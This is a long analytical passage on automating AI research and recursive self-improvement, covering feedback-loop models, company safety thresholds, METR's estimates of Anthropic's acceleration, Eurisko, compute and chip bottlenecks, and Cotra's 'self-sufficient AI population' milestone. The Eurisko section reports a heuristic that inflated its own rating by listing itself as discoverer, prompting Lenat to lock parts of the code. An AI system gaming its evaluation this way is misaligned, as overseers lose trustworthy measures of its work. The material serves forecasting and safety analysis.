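Progress speeds up by itself at first, but the growth rate peaks at 2.3 times its original value. After that, the increasing difficulty of finding improvements outweighs the speedup in the research cycle. With no human task left, the growth rate would be 4.4 times the original at the same level of efficiency, and still rising. If people kept only 1% of the work, the growth rate would peak at about 5 times the original.

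A small amount of indispensable human work can therefore end an acceleration early, but the argument doesn't show that the acceleration can't begin or would be too small to matter.

The bottleneck argument also applies only to work that AI can't do at all. Once AI can do a task badly, the laboratory can choose between waiting for a person and accepting a worse result. At adequacy, no human task is strictly indispensable. A laboratory may still prefer to keep its researchers, but they no longer impose an absolute limit on its speed. The argument therefore makes a better case for adequacy than for the AI Futures Project's milestone, where people have nothing left to contribute.

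### Acceleration before full automation, and fizzling after it

The opposing argument is that the feedback condition can hold while people still do part of the research, and can fail even after AI has replaced them all.

METR's findings show that research can speed up considerably before full automation. Cotra used them to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Progress comes from growth in training compute and from better methods. Growth in training compute had not sped up, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding them takes labour and experiment compute. If the two are equally important and AI has sped up only the labour, labour would need to be 4 to 9 times as productive (the square of 2 to 3).

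The gain also has to keep growing, because faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner. Cotra roughly estimates that it would need to be tenfold after several months at the new pace. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people.

Her estimate assumes that labour and compute matter equally, and she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. It is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the staff's figures very weak evidence, so they add little support for her estimate.

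A risk assessment that assumes danger begins at full automation could miss this kind of acceleration. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

Full automation would still matter, because a company could then expand its research workforce by running more copies of the AI. Eth and Davidson expect much faster progress from this alone, even if progress does not keep accelerating. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, some laboratories go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades and the laboratory needs more compute to reach superintelligence. In his own forecast in December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 60%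 chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of the automated coder, partly because he expected AI to speed up hardware production too.

### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies set their own thresholds for research automation in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. It requires stronger security at the High level, and at the Critical level OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

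In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it that August. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest published.

Anthropic's threshold comes from the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Cotra summarises it. The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company has since revised, also had two levels for machine-learning research.

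| Threshold | What has to happen | Ability or effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Effect |
| OpenAI, Critical, early sign | OpenAI has a superhuman research-scientist agent | Ability |
| OpenAI, Critical, late sign | AI brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months | Effect |
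| Anthropic | Progress runs, or the company expects it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Effect |
| Google DeepMind (2025), autonomy | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Ability |
| Google DeepMind (2025), uplift | AI substantially accelerates progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Effect |

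A threshold based on ability can give an early warning, because a company can test a model before using it widely, but only if the company knows what to test for. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's framework gives no criterion for a superhuman research scientist, although AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks.

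A threshold based on effect avoids this problem, but the company may cross it before noticing. OpenAI's late sign, for instance, takes several months to establish. OpenAI gives the example of speeding up the step from the model o1 to its successor o3 to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A doubling like Anthropic's would cut that to only ten weeks, far short of OpenAI's Critical level.

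OpenAI's framework equates the Critical level with fully automated research, but its lagging indicator doesn't require full automation. Laboratory B would qualify if its team of people and AI made progress five times as fast as in 2024, even though removing the people would halve its progress. Laboratory D needs no people, but it might never qualify if its research had become too hard to reach that speed.

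None of these thresholds directly tests whether acceleration is self-sustaining, because a very fast or fully automated laboratory can still have a feedback strength below one. OpenAI's late sign comes closest. It requires the faster pace to last for several months, and AI's contribution must keep growing during that time to offset the increasing difficulty of research. But a company could achieve that growth by buying more chips to run its AI.

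OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has since proposed a different kind of threshold, with shared limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they would be. Perplexity doesn't measure how much a model contributes to research. It can also miss improvements made after pretraining, when models learn much of what makes them useful as research agents.

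### How close Anthropic is to its threshold

In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

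The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a factor of 1.7. METR's later estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae.

Anthropic has therefore not reported a doubling, although it told investors in November that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra thinks it has already met it. Her reading is reasonable if one accepts METR's central estimate, but that estimate is sensitive to how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the latter figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

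The result also depends on the baseline. METR compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If an earlier sustained rate was 20% faster than METR's baseline, a factor of 1.9 over METR's baseline would be about 1.6 over the earlier rate.

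It is also unclear how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR guesses around 80%, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline. Anthropic would then miss the threshold if AI has to account for the whole doubling, but could still meet it if total progress has to double with AI as the main cause. ETV Bharat reports that in November Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stands against its policy.

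### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. These are OpenAI's best-known milestones, but they are not part of its safety policy.

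On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the earlier goal. Under OpenAI's definition, people direct the intern and give it clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. At least one account had set a higher expectation. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, a summary of an interview with Pachocki by the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, describes an autonomous intern that could tackle tasks of that length independently.

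The announcement shows that researchers had come to rely on AI. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top 10% used more than $7,000. AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since records began in January 2025, though the available compute had also grown. After attendance fell, one team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments.

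These figures measure activity more than independence. In OpenAI's breakdown of the agents' work, high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output. Success rates, as judged by another AI system, generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

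An intervention might be a brief clarification or a rescue from a dead end, so this figure alone doesn't measure how much help the agents needed. It suggests they would need some help on most longer tasks. If half of successful six-hour stretches needed no intervention, and each stretch were independent, only about 6% of successful 24-hour tasks would need none. The evidence fits OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction, but doesn't fit an intern that usually works alone for several days.

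OpenAI did not relate the intern to either level of its framework. Frequent use of capable agents resembles the High level, but that level depends on how much the agents help, and the announcement gives no overall estimate of this. Exame reports that Pachocki later attributed OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing capacity, and less to automation. His account contrasts with METR's view of Anthropic and makes it unlikely that AI had already produced the fivefold acceleration that OpenAI's late sign requires.

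The system OpenAI plans for March 2028 would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI still describes it as working under human supervision, so it might not amount to full automation. It could fall short of adequacy if it needed people's judgement to make progress, but if they supervised it only for safety, it might already be able to replace any of them. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it will slow or stop development if it can't adequately safeguard its systems.

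## Specialised AI researchers without general intelligence

An AI that could replace a laboratory's research staff might still be a poor lawyer, doctor or novelist. If such a specialist could drive AI self-improvement, self-sustaining acceleration might begin well before AI reaches general intelligence, and people who judge AI by its usefulness in their own jobs might not notice.

The argument for specialised AI researchers is that self-improvement requires only the abilities that lead to better algorithms. A model could find a cheaper way to train its successor without being able to advise on a divorce. The necessary abilities are unusually easy to train because much of the work can be checked reliably, for example by timing code or measuring a small model's training loss. AI companies also own the code and records of past experiments, and their staff are experts in the field they want to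 automate.

The argument against relying on specialised AI researchers is that AI research takes much more than optimisation. Somebody has to decide which medical texts belong in the training data, notice that two teams are working on the same problem, and persuade a hospital to share its records. Making a model better at law also requires people or systems that can tell good legal advice from bad, which an AI specialised in AI research may be unable to do.

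The point about law matters only if the specialist has to improve models at law, which it does not need to do to produce a better AI researcher.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for specialised AI researchers by separating narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Higher algorithmic efficiency raises both, but only narrow capabilities help researchers find further efficiency gains. The feedback condition therefore includes only narrow capabilities. If it holds, algorithmic efficiency accelerates regardless of what happens to broad capabilities.

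Whether broad capabilities follow depends on the pass-through, the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1% gain in efficiency. If the pass-through stays constant, broad capability accelerates too. The pass-through might shrink if, for example, more efficient training is enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but progress in medicine depends on data that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues include an extra term in the model, the superelasticity, which is the percentage change in the pass-through when efficiency rises by 1%. Broad capability accelerates only if the superelasticity and the total elasticity of the research loop add up to more than one.

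The table shows what happens to the laboratory from Eth and Davidson's accelerating example, which had a total elasticity of 1.42, if a 1% gain in efficiency at first raises broad capability by 0.5%. All figures are relative to the start.

| Quantity | Growth rate after a tenfold efficiency gain | Growth rate after a hundredfold efficiency gain | Level after a hundredfold efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
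| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.6x | 6.9x | 100x |
| Broad capability, constant pass-through | 2.6x | 6.9x | 10x |
| Broad capability, pass-through falls 37% per tenfold gain | 1.7x | 2.8x | 4.5x |
| Broad capability, pass-through falls 75% per tenfold gain | 0.7x | 0.4x | 2.2x |

The superelasticity is −0.2 in the third row and −0.6 in the fourth, so the sums are 1.22 and 0.82. In the fourth row, AI research keeps accelerating while the AI's usefulness elsewhere grows more and more slowly. That usefulness would never exceed 2.3 times its starting level, however efficient the algorithms became.

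Nobody has measured the pass-through to broad capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues guess that the superelasticity is close to zero for capability as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, because scores have risen steadily with each tenfold increase in training compute. But benchmarks tend to cover work that is easy to mark, so the index is weak evidence about capability in medicine or management.

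Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the clean division is also a simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and most coding. That would affect the economy, but very unevenly.

A specialist might even be too narrow for AI research itself. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole run 1.8 times as efficient, and no improvement to it could make the run more than twice as efficient. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can get only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up by itself for a while and then stalls until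 AI learns to improve the other process.

### Eurisko

Researchers tried to build a self-improving specialist more than 40 years ago. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat described a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising ideas, and could revise those heuristics.

Its predecessor, AM, had rediscovered parts of elementary mathematics by making small changes to short Lisp programs. Lenat came to think that this was partly luck, because many mathematical ideas can be written as very short programs in Lisp. Once AM's definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, its changes rarely produced anything useful, and it had no way to invent better heuristics. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM had made superintelligent machines seem very close, but that no automated super-mathematicians followed.

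Eurisko could invent heuristics. For example, after one of its generalisations turned out to be a mistake, it created a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. The journalist George Johnson writes that the creator listed on each concept's label was always Lenat at first, but was increasingly a heuristic.

Eurisko's greatest success came in a game in which players design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Most tournament entrants fielded about 20 large ships, each with one huge weapon. Eurisko's winning fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. The program had used 1,300 hours of computing time on the problem. Each morning Lenat had removed the heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

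These gains did not keep building on each other. Eurisko ran out of things to try with the fleets, and its list of tasks shrank until the program merged that list back into its general work on games. Many of the rules it had learned applied only to that year's version of the game, so they could hardly help it discover heuristics elsewhere. When Lenat let it change the code that controlled its own work, the changes always caused bugs. One heuristic reached almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. To stop this, Lenat had to prevent the program from changing some of its code.

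In 1983 Lenat still expected further progress, especially in designing three-dimensional chips. He later decided that programs like his knew far too little, and turned to Cyc, a project to give a computer a vast amount of everyday knowledge. In a 1987 paper, he and Edward Feigenbaum argued that general methods alone cannot narrow a search enough. Their argument supports the view that research needs wide knowledge, but it may not count against a specialised AI researcher built today, since language models acquire such knowledge in pretraining.

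Eurisko also lacked an important part of the self-improvement loop, because designing a better fleet did not make it better at designing the next one. A better training method, by contrast, can give a laboratory a more capable AI researcher. The cause of the stall is uncertain. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain AM's successes and failures.

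*[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that a process able to improve other processes should either stall or explode when turned on itself. Eurisko stalled, but a loop with a feedback strength just below one would neither stall nor explode, because it slows down only gradually.

### Many services instead of one researcher

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler imagined companies automating AI development with many specialised services, rather than a single program like Eurisko. One service might search earlier research, another write training code, and another test the resulting model. No service would need general intelligence or the ability to rewrite itself. Together, the services would produce better AI, which developers would use to build better services, including the ones that do the research.

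*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. It points out that recursive improvement does not require one AI to rewrite itself, and that a better component need not make the whole system better at research.

In the experiment with the order of training documents, one service rates the documents for difficulty, a second trains the models and a third compares their scores. Each could do its own job well without detecting that the ratings favour documents resembling the test questions. A fourth service could look for this kind of flaw, but somebody would have to realise that it was needed. People may become a bottleneck if they arrange the services, while an AI that arranges them needs much of the broad judgement that the individual services lack.

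Drexler thought the loop would still need some general ability. He expected the services together to be able to do any task, because they could develop a new service whenever one was missing. His argument is good evidence that no single agent has to be general, but it is little evidence that a system good only at AI research would be enough.

### Today's uneven models

Laboratories have so far relied mostly on broadly trained models for many roles. These models know something about almost every field, but their abilities are very uneven. Genewein and colleagues list recent feats such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafting repairs. Cunningham and colleagues cite companies' own reports that models generally beat people on optimisation problems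 when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but seldom solve complex debugging problems.

This pattern only partly fits a narrow acceleration. The models' strengths extend well beyond AI research, to security and mathematics, while one of their weaknesses, debugging, is a central part of AI research. Today's models are closer to specialists in work that a computer can check than to specialists in AI research. A self-improvement loop built on them could speed up for a while through optimisation, then stall until debugging and judgement improved.

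### How general an AI researcher has to be

In the online discussion of Steve Newman's criticism of *AI 2027*, one participant suggested that a "superhuman AI researcher", the scenario's term for an AI that makes human researchers obsolete, would have to beat people at basically everything except vision. Newman asked why vision should be the exception. If the AI had to be superhuman at creative writing to improve the writing of future models, he argued, it should also have to be superhuman at vision to improve their vision. If it didn't, there might be many other exceptions. He also thought the term was misleading because it suggests a much narrower set of skills than that definition requires.

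The participant replied that human researchers improve models' writing without being superhuman writers. An AI researcher would probably have to match people at most basic mental skills, including learning from few examples, but it could then learn other subjects as needed. Expertise outside software and machine learning would rarely matter, except perhaps for obtaining data from people, and AI might eventually manage without that data. The text already on the internet might be enough for creative writing.

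Eli Lifland had suggested leaving data aside. Another participant divided the work of building better models into algorithmic research, engineering, data, safety, products and physical infrastructure, and thought that even a fairly narrow definition of a superhuman researcher and coder would cover the first two.

The comparison with human researchers makes a convincing case that an AI researcher need not be superhuman in every field. AlphaZero's developers did not have to play Go better than the champions, because the rules determined who had won. But medicine has no such rules, so a laboratory that wants better diagnoses needs doctors to grade them or records of what happened to the patients. An AI researcher likewise needs a reliable way to judge results in each field it is meant to improve. Leaving data aside therefore omits the part of the problem where wide expertise matters most.

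### How narrow progress could become broad

A narrow AI researcher might discover a way around this requirement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, finds a learning method that needs very few examples. That method, combined with continual learning, could let a model pick up new kinds of work on the job.

If a model needs 100,000 graded examples to learn one kind of legal work, and a lawyer charges $50 to grade each one, the grading costs $5 million. A method 100 times as sample-efficient would cut that to $50,000, and a company could afford to repeat the process for hundreds of occupations. The pass-through from AI research to broad capabilities would then rise sharply instead of falling. Progress in some fields would still be slow, because when a treatment takes five years to show its effects, needing fewer patients to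 learn from doesn't shorten the wait.

It is unclear whether a narrow system could make such a discovery. Cunningham and colleagues think AI agents may remain worse at major breakthroughs of this kind than at measurable improvements to algorithms. The models in the TasteVal experiments only combined or modified known methods. However, a laboratory can measure sample efficiency by giving a learning method a fixed number of examples from an unfamiliar task and testing the result, so an AI could search for better methods by trial and error.

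The two sides also disagree about when sample-efficient learning would arrive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow AI researcher might discover it. According to the reply to Newman, a superhuman AI researcher would probably need it from the start. If the reply is right, acceleration from purely narrow AI would probably stall before AI could replace the human researchers, and broad abilities would arrive at about the same time as the superhuman researcher.

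People who think specialised AI is enough would expect algorithmic progress to keep accelerating, with staff and compute held fixed, before AI gets much better at messy work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this pattern more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. They suggest that AI might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry while progress in less self-contained fields remains slow. People who think research needs general ability would expect AI to become good at learning unfamiliar work before acceleration can last, and any earlier speed-up to fade as the easily measured improvements ran out.

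METR found that progress at Anthropic was faster on well-specified tasks, and that public models were weaker on tasks that need judgement. This pattern is consistent with both specialised AI and the early part of a period of rapid improvement, so METR's findings do not yet show which view is correct.

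## Limits set by compute, chips and factories

Every AI researcher, specialised or general, needs chips to test its ideas. Some people therefore argue that no ability would be enough to make self-improvement self-sustaining. A laboratory could run millions of brilliant AI researchers, but if they had to share the same chips for experiments, most of their ideas would go untested.

### Can research labour replace compute?

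Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Suppose AI increases a laboratory's research labour 100-fold while its chips stay the same. If labour is a good substitute for compute, the new researchers can design more informative experiments and reject weak ideas without testing them. If it is a poor substitute, they mostly wait for chips to become available to run their experiments.

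Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per worker. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If labour L and experiment compute E matter equally at the start, a standard formula for research effort is

(½ × E^s + ½ × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

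When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of E × L. The table shows how much research effort grows when only labour increases.

| σ | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35x | no limit |
| 1 | 10x | no limit |
| 0.89 | 7x | 325x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 2x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a fully automated laboratory with fixed compute. If σ is above 1, the usual condition that λ must exceed β applies in the long run. If σ is 1, the feedback strength is multiplied by labour's share of the research. With equal shares for labour and compute, the feedback strength in Eth and Davidson's accelerating example would fall from 1.71 to 0.85, and progress would slow down. If σ is below 1, any acceleration must eventually end unless ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill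 and Wu consider this exception implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

The limit might be far off, though. At 0.89, a hundredfold increase in labour helps almost as much as it does at 1, whereas at 0.5 the first few doublings provide nearly all the benefit.

### Evidence from companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute are strong substitutes.

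Their other calculation counts experiments near the size of the best models instead of raw compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but a leading model takes 100 times as much of it to train, an experiment at a tenth of the leading model's size costs ten times as much as before. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet the companies kept paying for them instead of relying more on people. The estimated σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

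The two results come from the same data. They conflict because one assumes research needs a certain amount of compute, while the other assumes it needs a certain number of trials at close to full size.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The second calculation therefore treats the number of large experiments as constant, and they acknowledge that it could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. In the first calculation, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the change turns the two inputs from substitutes into complements.

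The assumed ratio also looks doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. OpenAI reportedly classed $3 billion of its spending as training, so most of that must have paid for something other than final runs.

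*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two Chinese companies. Final runs took 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is rough because it relies on investor documents that included projections for the last months of 2024. All three percentages measure dollars spent, not calculations performed, and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

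This spending makes experiment compute one of the largest inputs to AI research, but it doesn't show how easily labour could replace that compute. A company that spends nine dollars on exploration for every dollar of final training may have no alternative, or it may be running many experiments that better researchers would skip.

### Algorithms that need scale

Training compute could also be a bottleneck. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most removals less than doubled the compute needed. Even after they added estimates for improvements they could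 not test, the total gain for small models was under 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain appears only in large models. The biggest source is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In small trials, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, its advantage grows to about 350-fold. Developers later corrected how they scaled their models by better balancing model size and training data, which adds another factor of 3.7. In total, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

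Progress could stall if compute stopped growing, even if algorithms kept improving. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Doubling compute to 20 units would then raise capability to 400.

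Past progress may also be a poor guide to what a laboratory with fixed compute could achieve. Cunningham and colleagues assumed in their calibration that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return to research of one. They report that Gundlach and colleagues' work implies efficiency growth of about 2.5 times a year at large scale and 1.5 times at small scale. If research effort still triples, the return falls to 0.83 or 0.37. At either value, progress would slow in a fully automated laboratory whose AI researchers increased only in number.

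The study has important limits. None of its Transformers had more than 29 million parameters, so its figures for large models depend on a very long extrapolation. It also ends in 2023, so it leaves out most of the reinforcement learning that made models better at reasoning. A leading laboratory that stopped buying chips would still have an enormous number of them, so it could keep using any algorithm that works best at its present scale and would miss out only on those that need a larger one.

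### Making better use of fixed compute

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. If trials at a thousandth of full size accurately predicted full-size results, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu note that a one-time gain would not change whether progress keeps accelerating. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small trials.

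Gundlach and colleagues' findings make this harder, because an idea that is valuable at full size may look mediocre in a small trial. Human researchers have made a related mistake. An influential 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training data was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. Developers corrected it two years later.

Better research taste would save compute by avoiding uninformative experiments. A laboratory could also shift its effort to work that takes little compute to test, such as improving the software around a model or reducing the compute the model needs. If the model needs less compute, the same chips can run more AI researchers. However, if labour and experiments are strong complements, those extra researchers would soon be waiting for compute to run their experiments.

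Cunningham and colleagues give a more fundamental reply, which is that algorithms may have favoured large scale because compute was growing. Companies that expected to have far more chips each year had little reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed number, and nobody could have tested algorithms that needed much more compute than anyone had. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips might look for methods suited to them, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

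Experiments inside AI companies could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and experiment compute, and comparing their progress. Since that would be expensive, a company could vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials.

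A large increase in labour would reveal σ more clearly than a small one. In the formula above, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 47% if σ is 2.58, by 41% if it is 1 and by 33% if it is 0.5, and a manager could hardly tell these apart. A hundredfold increase would multiply effort by 35, 10 or 2 respectively. No company can hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could give a few teams a hundred times as much AI labour, as long as the chips running it were not taken from their experiment budget.

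These trials have not yet resolved the question, and some theoretical work still does not address it. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can take over researchers' tasks but leaves bottlenecks in training and experiment compute to future research.

### Paying for more chips

Even if progress needs more compute, it could sustain itself if AI helped provide that compute. Better AI could earn the money for chips, design better ones or run the factories that make them. Compute would then be part of the feedback loop instead of an outside input.

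Forethought considers three such loops separately. It gives software improvements about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress without help from the other loops, chip technology improvements about 65%, and growth in chip production about 80%. These figures are subjective estimates. One reason to expect production to be more likely to sustain acceleration is that a second factory costs roughly as much as the first, while good ideas usually get harder to find. But factories take years to build, so this loop would be much slower than the software loop.

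*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one economic model. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better chips speed up work on software. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single effect would be enough. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The six-year figure depends on that assumption and on recent trends in AI continuing, so it is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

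The economic loop might already matter inside AI companies. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the research loop had a strength of 0.56 if the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff was real. Their wider condition requires the combined strength of the research and economic loops to exceed one. By a rough calculation from their figures, supplying the missing 0.44 through training compute alone would require a company's budget to almost triple over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year, so the economic loop could be just strong enough. If the productivity gain was only twofold, the budget would have to grow almost sixfold.

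This calculation assumes that better models caused all the growth in budgets and that buying more chips doesn't raise their price. Neither is likely. Investors also provide much of the money because they expect future profits, and they could stop while the models are still improving.

Spending on compute also cannot keep tripling every year for long. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Three more triplings would bring that to $1.35 trillion in 2029. The whole industry's capital spending is only now approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects building compute even faster to require dramatic economic changes.

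AI could enlarge the economy enough to pay for this, but there is little sign of that so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Local opposition can also slow construction, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

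### Building chips without people

Developers can buy more chips only if someone can make them. Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, also applies her levels of adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI production, which includes chip factories, the machines inside them and the power plants that supply them. She expects AI to reach all three levels in research first. The resulting AI could then learn physical work from far less data than today's systems need, and progress in production would depend mostly on building enough robots.

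In an essay from the start of 2026, Cotra defines a further milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, as AI systems that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. They would have to maintain power plants, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and find replacements for materials that ran out. Besides the necessary skills, they would need robots and factories already in place. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

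The writer Timothy B. Lee sees less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen. He raised several objections in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra.

- *Hands.* Robots can walk and dance, but they lack the sense of touch and fine control that people use to pick up a fragile object.
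- *Repairs.* A human body can work for decades. A robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out is not worth using.
- *Scale.* Going from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap robots might take 10 to 20 years. Simple delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago still haven't.
- *Unwritten knowledge.* If everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks.

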